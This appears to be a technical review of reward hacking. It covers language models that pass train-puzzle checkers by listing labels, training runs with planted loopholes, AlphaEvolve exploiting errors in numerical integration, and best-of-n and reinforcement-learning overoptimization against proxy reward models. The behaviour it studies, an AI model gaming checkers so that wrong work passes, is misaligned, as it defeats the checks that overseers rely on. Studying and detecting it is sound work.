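The number of attempts needed to find a table of memorized answers also depends on the information the search has. If the tests are visible, the search can copy the answers. If it gets only a single pass or fail for the whole suite, it has to guess them, and with ten tests and a thousand possible answers to each, there are 10^30 possible tables. If the checker reports a verdict for each test separately, a thousand attempts are enough, since each attempt can try one value on all ten tests at once. Feedback that helps a search find correct solutions therefore also makes memorization easier.

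### Models that list labels instead of stating a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains, their cars and the direction each train travels, and asks for a minimal rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the model's answer to the same trains and accepts it if every direction comes out right. It therefore also accepts a list of each train's direction ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east", and so on).

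Some answers put the list in the form of a rule. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, each identified by name. To catch both forms, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car but kept the colours and other properties the same. A rule about red cars still gives the right directions after the renaming, but a list fails because the names in it no longer exist. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed on the original puzzle and failed on the renamed one. This doesn't catch a rule that fits the trains by coincidence, so the counts cover only one type of error.

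They ran each model once on 1,000 puzzles in four difficulty tiers. The table gives results for the 250 hardest. The error share is calculated from the reported accuracy and shortcut figures.

| Model | Correct under renaming | Shortcuts | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 96% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 35% |
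| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 1% |

On the easiest 250 puzzles, none of these five models produced a shortcut. Across all the models tested, the ten easier levels yielded 40 shortcuts and the ten harder levels 458. This fits the argument that shortcuts appear when they take less effort than the correct solution, because a harder puzzle makes the rule harder to find but hardly changes the effort of writing a list. The relevant effort is therefore reasoning, not length, since in the red-car example the one-line rule is shorter than the list of ten trains.

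The effort setting controls how much GPT-5 mini reasons before it answers, and its total output rose from 1.2 million tokens at low effort to 13.1 million at high effort. It produced no lists at low effort, where they should be most common if a list needs almost no reasoning. Helff and colleagues suggest that larger models fall back on listing when they can't find the rule. If so, the reasoning needed to produce a list includes the reasoning the model does on other approaches first.

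A simple example gives the same pattern. Suppose that the rules of 100 puzzles take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 units of reasoning to find, and that the model turns to a list after slightly more than 60 units on any puzzle. With a budget of 50 units, it solves 50 puzzles and lists none. With 70 units, it solves 60 and lists 40, so the error share rises from zero to 40%. Extending the search on one puzzle never changes an answer the model has already returned, but over a set of puzzles the extra budget goes to the unsolved ones, whose rules take the most reasoning to find. The earlier calculation with fixed odds did not include this way for more steps to raise the error share.

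On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5 mini produced about 90 more correct rules at high effort than at low effort, but also 59 more lists. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a list does. GPT-5 produced more correct rules and fewer lists than GPT-5 mini, which suggests that a more capable model finds the rule before it resorts to a list.

The evidence that training causes the behaviour is partly observational. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by rewarding answers that an automatic checker accepts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which Helff and colleagues class as trained without RLVR, produced no shortcuts. But they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two open models that were trained with RLVR, OLMo-3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters, also produced no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR training, produced 13.

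Their controlled experiment provides stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original checker and the other by the check with renamed objects. In the first run, the scores under the two checks rose together until about step 250. The original checker's score then kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum reward of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed close to zero. The result comes from one small model and one type of puzzle, but the checker was the only difference between the runs.

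### Detecting an error by how little reasoning it needs

If wrong solutions that pass a checker take less effort to find than correct ones, that difference should help expose them. Wang, Joshi and colleagues tried this in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025). They cut off a model's written reasoning at several points, forced it to answer at once, and recorded how often the answer earned the reward. Their score is the area under the curve of reward against the fraction of reasoning kept. The area is about 0.9 if a model's answers pass from 10% of the reasoning onward, and about 0.1 if they pass only from 90% onward.

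Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics and coding problems with planted loopholes. In one mathematics setting, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. In one coding setting, the checker accepted any program containing the word "else". They labelled an answer as a hack if it earned the reward only because of the loophole, which they tested by supplying a wrong hint or removing the flaw from the checker. They set the threshold for suspicion at the model's average score before training.

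They compared the truncation method with a larger language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating. They scored both by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the hacks and raises few false alarms. For a model trained with hints in every problem, the truncation method reached nearly 1.0 in mathematics, while the larger model levelled off near 0.7. In coding, the truncation method scored 0.6 and the larger model below 0.1. When only about a quarter of the mathematics problems contained hints, the truncation method still scored above 0.8. The larger model did badly because the written reasoning often looked sound. With the negative-number loophole, some models worked through the problem as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the answer.

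In another experiment from the same work, Wang and colleagues made the loophole harder to exploit. They replaced the hint with a small calculation, so that "12" became "3×3+3", and then required up to three such calculations. A 7-billion-parameter model given the plain answer reached nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each added calculation delayed this, but every version ended up near the maximum, as one would expect if even three calculations are easier than solving the problem.

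Low effort does not prove an error, because a model also needs little reasoning on a problem it finds easy or a multiple-choice question where it can guess. The threshold fails if the starting model already exploits the loophole, because its score is then high. Wang and colleagues also expect, but did not test, that penalizing high scores in training would produce models that still exploit loopholes but pass only after their full reasoning. An error that takes as much reasoning to exploit as the problem takes to solve correctly would not show up in the curve.

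### Numerical loopholes in mathematical search

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical objects by having a language model modify programs and keeping those that score well. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied it to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the scoring code instead of genuine solutions. They don't say how often this happened, but for several problems they describe how it arose and what they did about it.

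The clearest case was the first problem tried with AlphaEvolve, which was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. For each shift between 0 and 1, the overlap is the integral of the function multiplied by its shifted copy. The score is the smallest overlap divided by the square of the total area under the function. Mathematicians had proved that the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring code estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimate and got an impossibly high score.

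Suppose the code estimates a function's area by sampling it at a thousand evenly spaced points. It will miss the area under a tall, narrow spike between two of them. If it still catches the spike when calculating the overlap, the score comes out too high. A correct solution was hard to find (earlier researchers had called the numerical problem difficult), while an irregular function only needed spikes that fell between the sample points.

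Georgiev and colleagues say they would now limit the search to bounded step functions with fixed step sizes, a setup that improved the known bounds on similar problems. For these functions, the integrals become finite sums that a computer can evaluate without sampling. The overlap also varies linearly between shifts that are whole multiples of the step, so checking finitely many shifts is enough to find the smallest overlap. This closes the loophole by restricting the search to candidates that the checker can evaluate correctly.

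On other problems they made the checker itself more exact:

- For a problem about where a function and its Fourier transform change sign, they compared a fast checker that used rounded arithmetic and was "leaky" with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For a related problem about packing spheres, they had to use extended precision and exact fractions.
- For a problem about how many spheres can touch a central one, the code added up the overlaps between spheres. Once the total fell below about 10^−20, a mathematical argument could turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. In eleven dimensions this raised the known number from 592 to 593.
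- For polynomials that should stay nearly constant in size around a circle, they checked a modest number of points during the search and more of them afterwards.

Exact arithmetic doesn't help when the score measures the wrong thing. On a problem about how slowly a quantity can grow as sets of numbers get larger, AlphaEvolve found examples that seemed to beat a known growth rate. The calculation was correct for sets of that size, but Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage existed only because the sets were relatively small and would disappear in the limit. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, accordingly relies on the mathematician to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

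A surprising score can also be right. On a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve found that the set of valid constants was slightly larger than Georgiev and colleagues had believed. They had required the roots to add up to zero but overlooked a consequence of that condition. Another mathematician later proved the inequalities that the search had suggested.

### When the intended solution is the cheaper one

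A search is more likely to find the solution its designer intended when a general rule is easier to find than any error the checker accepts. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that this is one reason to search over programs instead of directly over objects. For example, the Hoffman–Singleton graph joins 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a four-sided loop. Listing its 175 lines takes 350 numbers, but a short program can generate it. Many different programs can do so, while the messy, nearly optimal arrangements in which an ordinary search gets stuck may have no short program.

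They also discouraged tables by scoring each program on many problem sizes at once. For a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, they scored programs over many primes, and AlphaEvolve found a construction that works for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Programs also generalized better when the system saw earlier solutions only for small sizes. These methods help if the accepted wrong solution that is easiest to find is a table, but they would not rule out a short one like the empty list.

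Training a language model on human work gives general programs another advantage, since people mostly write programs of that kind. Suppose the model knows the algorithm in the 1,000-token program so well that each token takes an average of 0.005 bits. The whole program then takes 5 bits, so the model produces it with probability 1 in 32. Copying a test case into a table takes 0.1 bits at the same rate. But a model that has learned from ordinary code rarely starts such a table, so suppose that starting one takes 10 bits. The table then takes more bits than the program however few tests there are, even though it is far shorter when there are only ten.

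The general program's advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. If the algorithm is unfamiliar and each token adds 0.05 bits, the general program takes 50 bits. The table takes 10 + 0.1n bits, so it is the more probable answer when there are fewer than 400 tests. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4o is a real example of a model for which the table is less probable than the general program. It solved 95% of the easiest train puzzles and 1% of the hardest, and never listed labels in 1,000 attempts. When it failed, the checker almost always rejected its answer. A model like that has a low error share without being good at the task, and training that rewards only passing can make it much more likely to start a table.

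### How to measure which is cheaper

A designer can measure how hard correct and wrong answers are to find by drawing many answers from the starting model on one task, keeping those that pass the checker, and having a stricter judge label them. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 answers pass and the judge finds 20 errors among them. The model gives a correct answer nine times as often as an accepted error, so correct answers take about 3.2 fewer bits to find. If a harder version of the task yields 5 correct answers and 20 accepted errors, the errors take 2 fewer bits to find, and the crossover lies somewhere between the two versions. Moya and colleagues prove that a complete record of training looks the same whether or not the accepted answers include errors, so it could not replace the judge.

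The measurement has to be made task by task, because a benchmark average can look reassuring when most tasks are easy, even if nearly every accepted answer to the hard ones is wrong, as with GPT-5 nano. Repeating the measurement with different reasoning limits and different numbers of tests also helps. If memorization is the problem, the error share should fall as the number of tests passes the crossover. If the share stays the same, the easiest error to find probably takes the same amount of search however many tests there are, and the designer needs a different kind of test rather than more of the same.

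Sampling can miss rare errors. If a sample of 1,000 answers contains no errors, the designer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 0.3%. An error with a probability of one in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000 draws, but a search of a million draws would produce it about ten times on average. Such an error hardly matters on a task where correct answers are common, but it could account for most of what the checker accepts if the model almost never succeeds.

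*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes looking for such errors by fuzzing the checker before training, without sampling from the model. Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find its faults, which here are wrong answers that the checker accepts. It can find an error that appears in no sample, but it does not measure how likely a model is to produce that error. For a short answer, the designer can calculate this probability directly, because a language model assigns a probability to any text. For an answer that follows a long stretch of reasoning, the total probability is a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it, which the designer can usually only estimate by sampling.

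## Choosing the highest-scoring of many attempts

When correct answers are common, a rare error hardly matters under a pass/fail checker, but it can decide the result under a graded one. Suppose one answer in 100,000 contains an error that makes it score higher than any correct answer. A search that keeps the highest-scoring of a million draws has a 99.995% chance of returning such an answer, however many correct answers it also finds.

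A candidate can score highest because it is good or because the checker overrates it, so picking the top scorer selects for the checker's errors as well as for quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. The damage from this selection depends on how large the checker's errors can get and whether they are related to quality.

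### Errors unrelated to quality

In the simplest model, the proxy score is the gold score plus a random error that is independent of it. Gao and colleagues show that if both parts are normally distributed, a candidate with proxy score p has an expected gold score of

E[gold | proxy = p] = mean(gold) + (p − mean(gold) − mean(error)) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in proxy scores that comes from real differences in quality. Suppose the gold score and the error both have mean 0 and variance 1. The fraction is then one half, so the expected gold score is half the proxy score. The proxy score has variance 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so best of 10 gives an average proxy score of about 2.18 and an average gold score of about 1.09.

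| Draws | Proxy score of the chosen answer | Its gold score | Gold score with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between the proxy and gold scores grows from 1.09 at ten draws to 2.29 at a thousand. A designer who needs a gold score of 3 and sees a proxy score of 4.58 would wrongly conclude that the answer is good enough. But the gold score also rises with the number of draws, and choosing by the proxy score always gives 71% of the gold score that a perfect checker would give.

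A noisier checker slows the gain without reversing it. If the error has variance 9, the gold score is a tenth of the proxy score. Best of 1,000 then gives a proxy score of 10.25 and a gold score of 1.03, which is still better than the gold score of 0.49 from best of 10. If independent, normally distributed noise were the only problem, more draws would take more computation but would never make the expected answer worse.

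Gao and colleagues found that the gold score eventually falls, so there must be another cause as well. They think the main one is that strong selection picks answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Noise can also behave differently if very large errors are too common, as in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how heavy-tailed errors affect selection. In one of its models, the search accepts a random answer whose proxy score is above a threshold, and the threshold rises as the search gets stronger. Best-of-n works much like this, with a threshold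 that rises with n.

The table gives the expected gold score of the accepted answers for three kinds of independent error, assuming gold scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The power-law error is always at least 1 and exceeds z with probability 1/z³.

| Error | Threshold 3 | Threshold 10 | Threshold 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 50 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
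| Power law | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

With normal errors, a total of 10 is most likely to come from gold and error contributing about 5 each, because a single value of 10 is far rarer than two values of 5. With power-law errors, a high total is most likely to come from one large error. At a threshold of 100, an extra unit of gold then raises an answer's chance of acceptance by only about 3%, so the accepted answers are barely better than random ones. With exponential errors, the borderline case, an extra unit of gold multiplies the chance of acceptance by the same factor at any high threshold, so the gain in gold levels off as the threshold rises.

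Heavy tails also make extreme scores easy to find. About one draw in 940 scores above 10 with the power-law error, compared with roughly one in 1.3 trillion with the normal error.

Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both extremes. In their Theorem 5, the expected gold score of accepted answers returns to the average of unselected answers as the threshold t rises, a result they call "catastrophic Goodhart". The theorem assumes that error and gold are independent, that gold has a finite mean, and that the error is "subexponential". This condition is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and it implies that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. The tail of the gold score must also be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. In Theorem 6, the error is again independent of gold, but its tail is thinner than any exponential,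 so the chance of exceeding t + 1 becomes a negligible fraction of the chance of exceeding t. If the gold score has a finite mean and no upper limit, its expected value among accepted answers grows without limit as the threshold rises.

Theorem 6 describes only the limit of large n, and the gold score can fall before n gets that large. Suppose a checker measures the gold score exactly, except that a fault adds 100 points to one answer in a thousand, regardless of quality. This error is independent of gold and has a maximum, so its tail is as light as possible. Best of 100 gives a gold score of about 2.3, but best of 1,000 gives 1.4 and best of 3,000 gives 0.9, because the search becomes more likely to return an answer that received the extra points. With more draws, the search finds many such answers and picks the best of them, so the gold score recovers to about 1.5 at 10,000 draws and 2.5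 at 100,000. Independent noise that is far enough from normal can therefore make longer search harmful over a wide range of n, even if its tail is light.

Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, a penalty on the model's KL divergence from its starting point. Suppose the error follows the power law described earlier, and the model learns to give answers with errors over 10,000 once in a thousand attempts. These answers originally had a probability of one in a trillion, yet the change adds only about 0.02 nats of KL divergence and raises the average proxy score by about 15. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, some change of this kind can achieve any average proxy score with arbitrarily small KL divergence. They do not claim that training would usually find such a change, and think it more likely that the proxy score and the KL divergence would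 both grow.

### Testing reward models for heavy tails

If a reward model's scores are light-tailed, its errors almost certainly are too, so Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two openly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 random strings of tokens were close to normal, as were Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a language model. Starling's scores on random strings were harder to classify but consistent with a light tail.

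Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring strings, using a method designed to find inputs that break language models. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the language model was extremely unlikely to write it. Making the model produce it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is an inefficient way to get a high score, unlike in the heavy-tailed case.

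This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the search covered very few of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. Kwa and colleagues also note that heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world, so future rewards may have heavy-tailed errors. Capping the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart but can introduce a new mistake. For instance, if a trading program's rewards are capped, they no longer reflect the size of very large gains and losses.

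Kwa and colleagues have the least trust in the assumption that the checker's error is independent of the gold score. In their example, gold is a standard normal variable and the checker is exact except on middling answers, those with gold between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with variance 4. The noise averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail. But at a threshold of 6, middling answers pass about once in 800 draws, while answers with gold above 6 appear about once in a billion. The expected gold score of accepted answers stays below 1 however high the threshold, whereas under Theorem 6 it would grow without limit if the error were independent. They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

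### How many turning points there can be

Khalaf and colleagues study the shapes that the whole curve of true reward (their term for the gold score) can take as selection gets stronger. They replace each proxy score with its percentile u among answers from the starting model. The percentile of the answer that best-of-n returns then has density n × u^(n−1), which concentrates near the top as n grows.

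In Khalaf and colleagues' illustration, the true reward is proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), scaled so that its maximum is 1. It rises slowly, peaks at the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the top, so the checker is a good guide except among the answers it scores highest. The expected true reward is 0.19 for one draw, 0.68 for the best of 12 or 13, 0.27 for the best of 100 and 0.03 for the best of 1,000. They call the setting at which expected true reward peaks the hacking threshold, because beyond it the proxy score and the KL divergence continue to rise while the true reward falls.

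Their Theorem 1 concerns selection methods with a single strength parameter, such as n, and makes two assumptions about them:

- Stronger selection shifts probability towards higher proxy scores throughout the ranking. For any two strengths, the ratio of an answer's probability under the stronger one to its probability under the weaker one rises with its proxy score.
- The rate at which the logarithm of an answer's probability changes with strength is continuous and also rises with the proxy score.

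Best-of-n meets both conditions, so by the theorem, the expected value of any bounded, non-negative true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. It could rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

As stated, the theorem is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers in the bottom half of the proxy ranking and for those between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n then has an expected true reward of 0.5^n + 0.99^n − 0.9^n. This is 0.59 for one draw, 0.37 for three, 0.71 for 25 and almost 0 for 1,000, so the curve has two turning points. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the true reward has at most one turning point along the proxy ranking, as in the paper's illustration.

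The correction matters in practice because Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem to find the best n. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and looks for the n at which the true reward stops changing. If there are two such points, it may return the worse one, such as 3 instead of 25 in the example above. Plotting the estimated true reward for every n avoids this without extra data. The sample has to be large, though. The result of best of 1,000 depends largely on the top thousandth of the ranking, and a hundred scored answers would usually include none from that range.

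They also tested a gentler method called soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, with odds that favour higher proxy scores. In one test, they generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ranking at the top. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with well-chosen odds gave an expected true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 draws. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some of the runs, true reward rose and then fell as n grew. In others, the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, and the best policy was not to select by proxy score at all.

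### The rise and fall on school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported the pattern in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, an early study of best-of-n for reasoning. They created GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems. They trained one language model to generate solutions and another, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. The verifier learned from 100 generated solutions to each training problem, labelled only by whether the final answer was right, so a solution that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning counted as correct.

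A 6-billion-parameter verifier choosing among 100 solutions per test problem slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. Performance improved up to 400 solutions and then declined. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that beyond that point, the risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier outweighs the benefit of more search. They used 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit with modest computation.

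They also let several of the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer, so that it depended less on the single top one. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. This helps if solutions that fool the verifier reach different wrong answers while correct ones agree, but it would not help if most of the top-ranked solutions made the same mistake.

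### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, address the cause Gao and colleagues suspected, that strong selection picks answers unlike those the reward model can judge. They train a smaller network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. Its predictions are less accurate for unusual answers than for familiar ones, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the reward model's score and return the answer with the highest adjusted score.

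They drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, and tested the method on GSM8K and two harder sets, MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks). They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of draws and then at 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
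|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the fall on all three tests but did not remove it. Yu, Wu and Block's figures show a drop of 1.5 points on GSM8K, although they describe accuracy there as rising throughout. In a separate comparison of designs, one version of the predictor finished at its peak of 82.2% on GSM8K. On BigBench-Hard, the test furthest from the predictor's training data, the reward model with the penalty still lost 7.5 points.

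On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked better than using both scores. The reward model's scores were leading the search away from correct answers on those sets, and no choice of n would have fixed that.

One GSM8K problem asks for the difference between the amounts of laundry that two people do, and the right answer is 100 pounds. Out of 1,000 answers, the reward model gave its highest score to a long, step-by-step solution that used the wrong person's laundry in one step and arrived at 50. With the penalty, that solution dropped to 996th place. Yu, Wu and Block think the predictor responded to the solution's format, since the solution left out the final line that the instructions asked for. The penalty may therefore have caught the mistake only indirectly, and a wrong answer in the usual format might still rank high.

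Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's representations more accurately but made selection worse. They were accurate on unusual answers too, so their errors were a weaker sign that an answer was unusual. The penalty helped much less when the predictor's target was a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model. At the best setting for each, accuracy at 512 draws was 74.9% with the random network and 81.0% with the reward model.

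The penalty is also a fixed score, so a longer search is more likely to pick answers that it scores wrongly. With the penalty alone, performance still fell 0.9 to 1.7 points from its peak by 512 draws. The penalty can also reject a correct answer for being unusual, which matters more on tasks where the best solutions look unlike anything in the training data.

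## Measured curves of proxy score against true score

The accuracy figures above show that a longer search can do worse, but each set covers only one or two checkers. A designer would like to know in advance how far a search against a particular checker can go before results get worse, and how much a better checker would help. That requires gold scores at many search strengths for many checkers, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues were able to collect that many because a reward model supplied them, and many later researchers have kept their design.

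### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used the same setting as InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that used human preferences to train language models to follow written instructions. Their gold model was the project's reward model, which had 6 billion parameters. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the other 10,000 for testing. They left out two smaller proxies that predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance.

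Next they searched against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score of the resulting answers. In most experiments the policy, the model that writes the answers, had 1.2 billion parameters. They shifted the scores so that the policy's answers averaged zero before any search, and scaled the gold score to have a variance of 1.

Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. This is a pattern in averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look quite different. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and these are some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked:

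| Draws | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. They take the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n, the gold score R follows

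R(d) = d (α − β d)

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the search method. In both laws, α determines the early rise and β the later fall.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola with slope α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) The gold score falls back to zero at d = α/β, and any further search returns answers worse than the policy's first attempt.

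To turn d into a number of draws, recall that best-of-n has a divergence of about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is close to log n − 1 for large n. Here is the curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws. It then falls slowly, returning to zero only at d = 4, or about 24 million draws. If a better proxy halved β, the peak would move to d = 4 and double in height, so the best number of draws would rise from about 150 to about 24 million.

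For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is zero where log d = α/β − 1. The law can't be right near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried a version with log(1 + d), which makes that slope finite, but it predicted scores at larger distances much less accurately.

The researchers chose both formulas by trying several on their own data, so a good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The best-of-n law has stronger support because they settled on it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they ran the search to n = 60,000. Although that is sixty times as many draws, it raises d only from 2.43 to 3.16. The reinforcement-learning law also extrapolated well when they fitted it to the early part of each run, but they had already seen the later part when they chose the formula.

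"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found no satisfactory law for the proxy score. The score grows roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line fits it badly. The gold score is therefore easier to predict than the proxy score, which is the one a designer would see during a search.

### Better proxies and larger policies

With a larger proxy, the true score peaks later and higher. Both constants in the best-of-n law, α and β, change smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. In the reinforcement-learning law, α is the same for every size and only β falls as the proxy grows. Gao and colleagues attribute α largely to ordinary noise in the proxy and β to its mistakes on answers unlike its training data, so they interpret the fall in β as a sign that larger proxies are more robust to unusual answers.

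More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though the constants changed less regularly with data than with proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the proxy's error on held-out comparisons only from 0.686 to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Guessing gives an error of 0.693.

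Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that a proxy's held-out error predicts how much search it can take, whatever mix of model size and training data produced the error. Later work gives this link less support. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and models of similar accuracy led to different results. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) saved a 4-billion-parameter judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy for creative writing. The version that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time.

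Gao and colleagues' results on policy size go against the claim that a stronger searcher does more damage. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters on the same proxy. The larger policy wrote better answers before the search and gained less from it, but the KL divergence at which its gold score peaked and the gap between its proxy and gold scores were almost the same as for the smaller policy. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner. One possible explanation they give is that a larger policy only models human writing more accurately, without searching the proxy any harder.

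Two sizes are weak evidence for a trend. Gao and colleagues also say that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their laws may break down for models that are. Raychev and colleagues found that when judges reasoned before giving a verdict, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps and a 4-billion one after about 320, though steps and KL divergence are different measures of search.

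### Penalties, fresh proxies and comparing methods

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, a penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping early. The policy moved less far, but its gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. The proxy score at that divergence was higher with the penalty, so the gap between the two scores was wider. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

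PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in the experiments, already limits how far each update moves the policy, which also slows its drift from the starting policy. The researchers could not identify why this limit led to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

A more promising remedy is to collect new comparisons partway through and train a new proxy. If each of k proxies covers an equal part of the distance d, and α and β stay the same throughout, the reinforcement-learning law becomes

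R(d) = d (α − β log d + β log k)

The run then consists of k short climbs, each with a fresh proxy, and the peak moves k times as far out and becomes k times as high. This scaling can't hold for large k, because the law fails at very small distances. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction. The gain comes from replacing the checker during the search, which a designer with a fixed checker can't do.

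KL divergence is a poor common scale for comparing the two search methods. Best-of-n reaches a divergence of about log n nats, while the divergence in reinforcement learning grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. At the same divergence, reinforcement learning has produced less improvement and less damage. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

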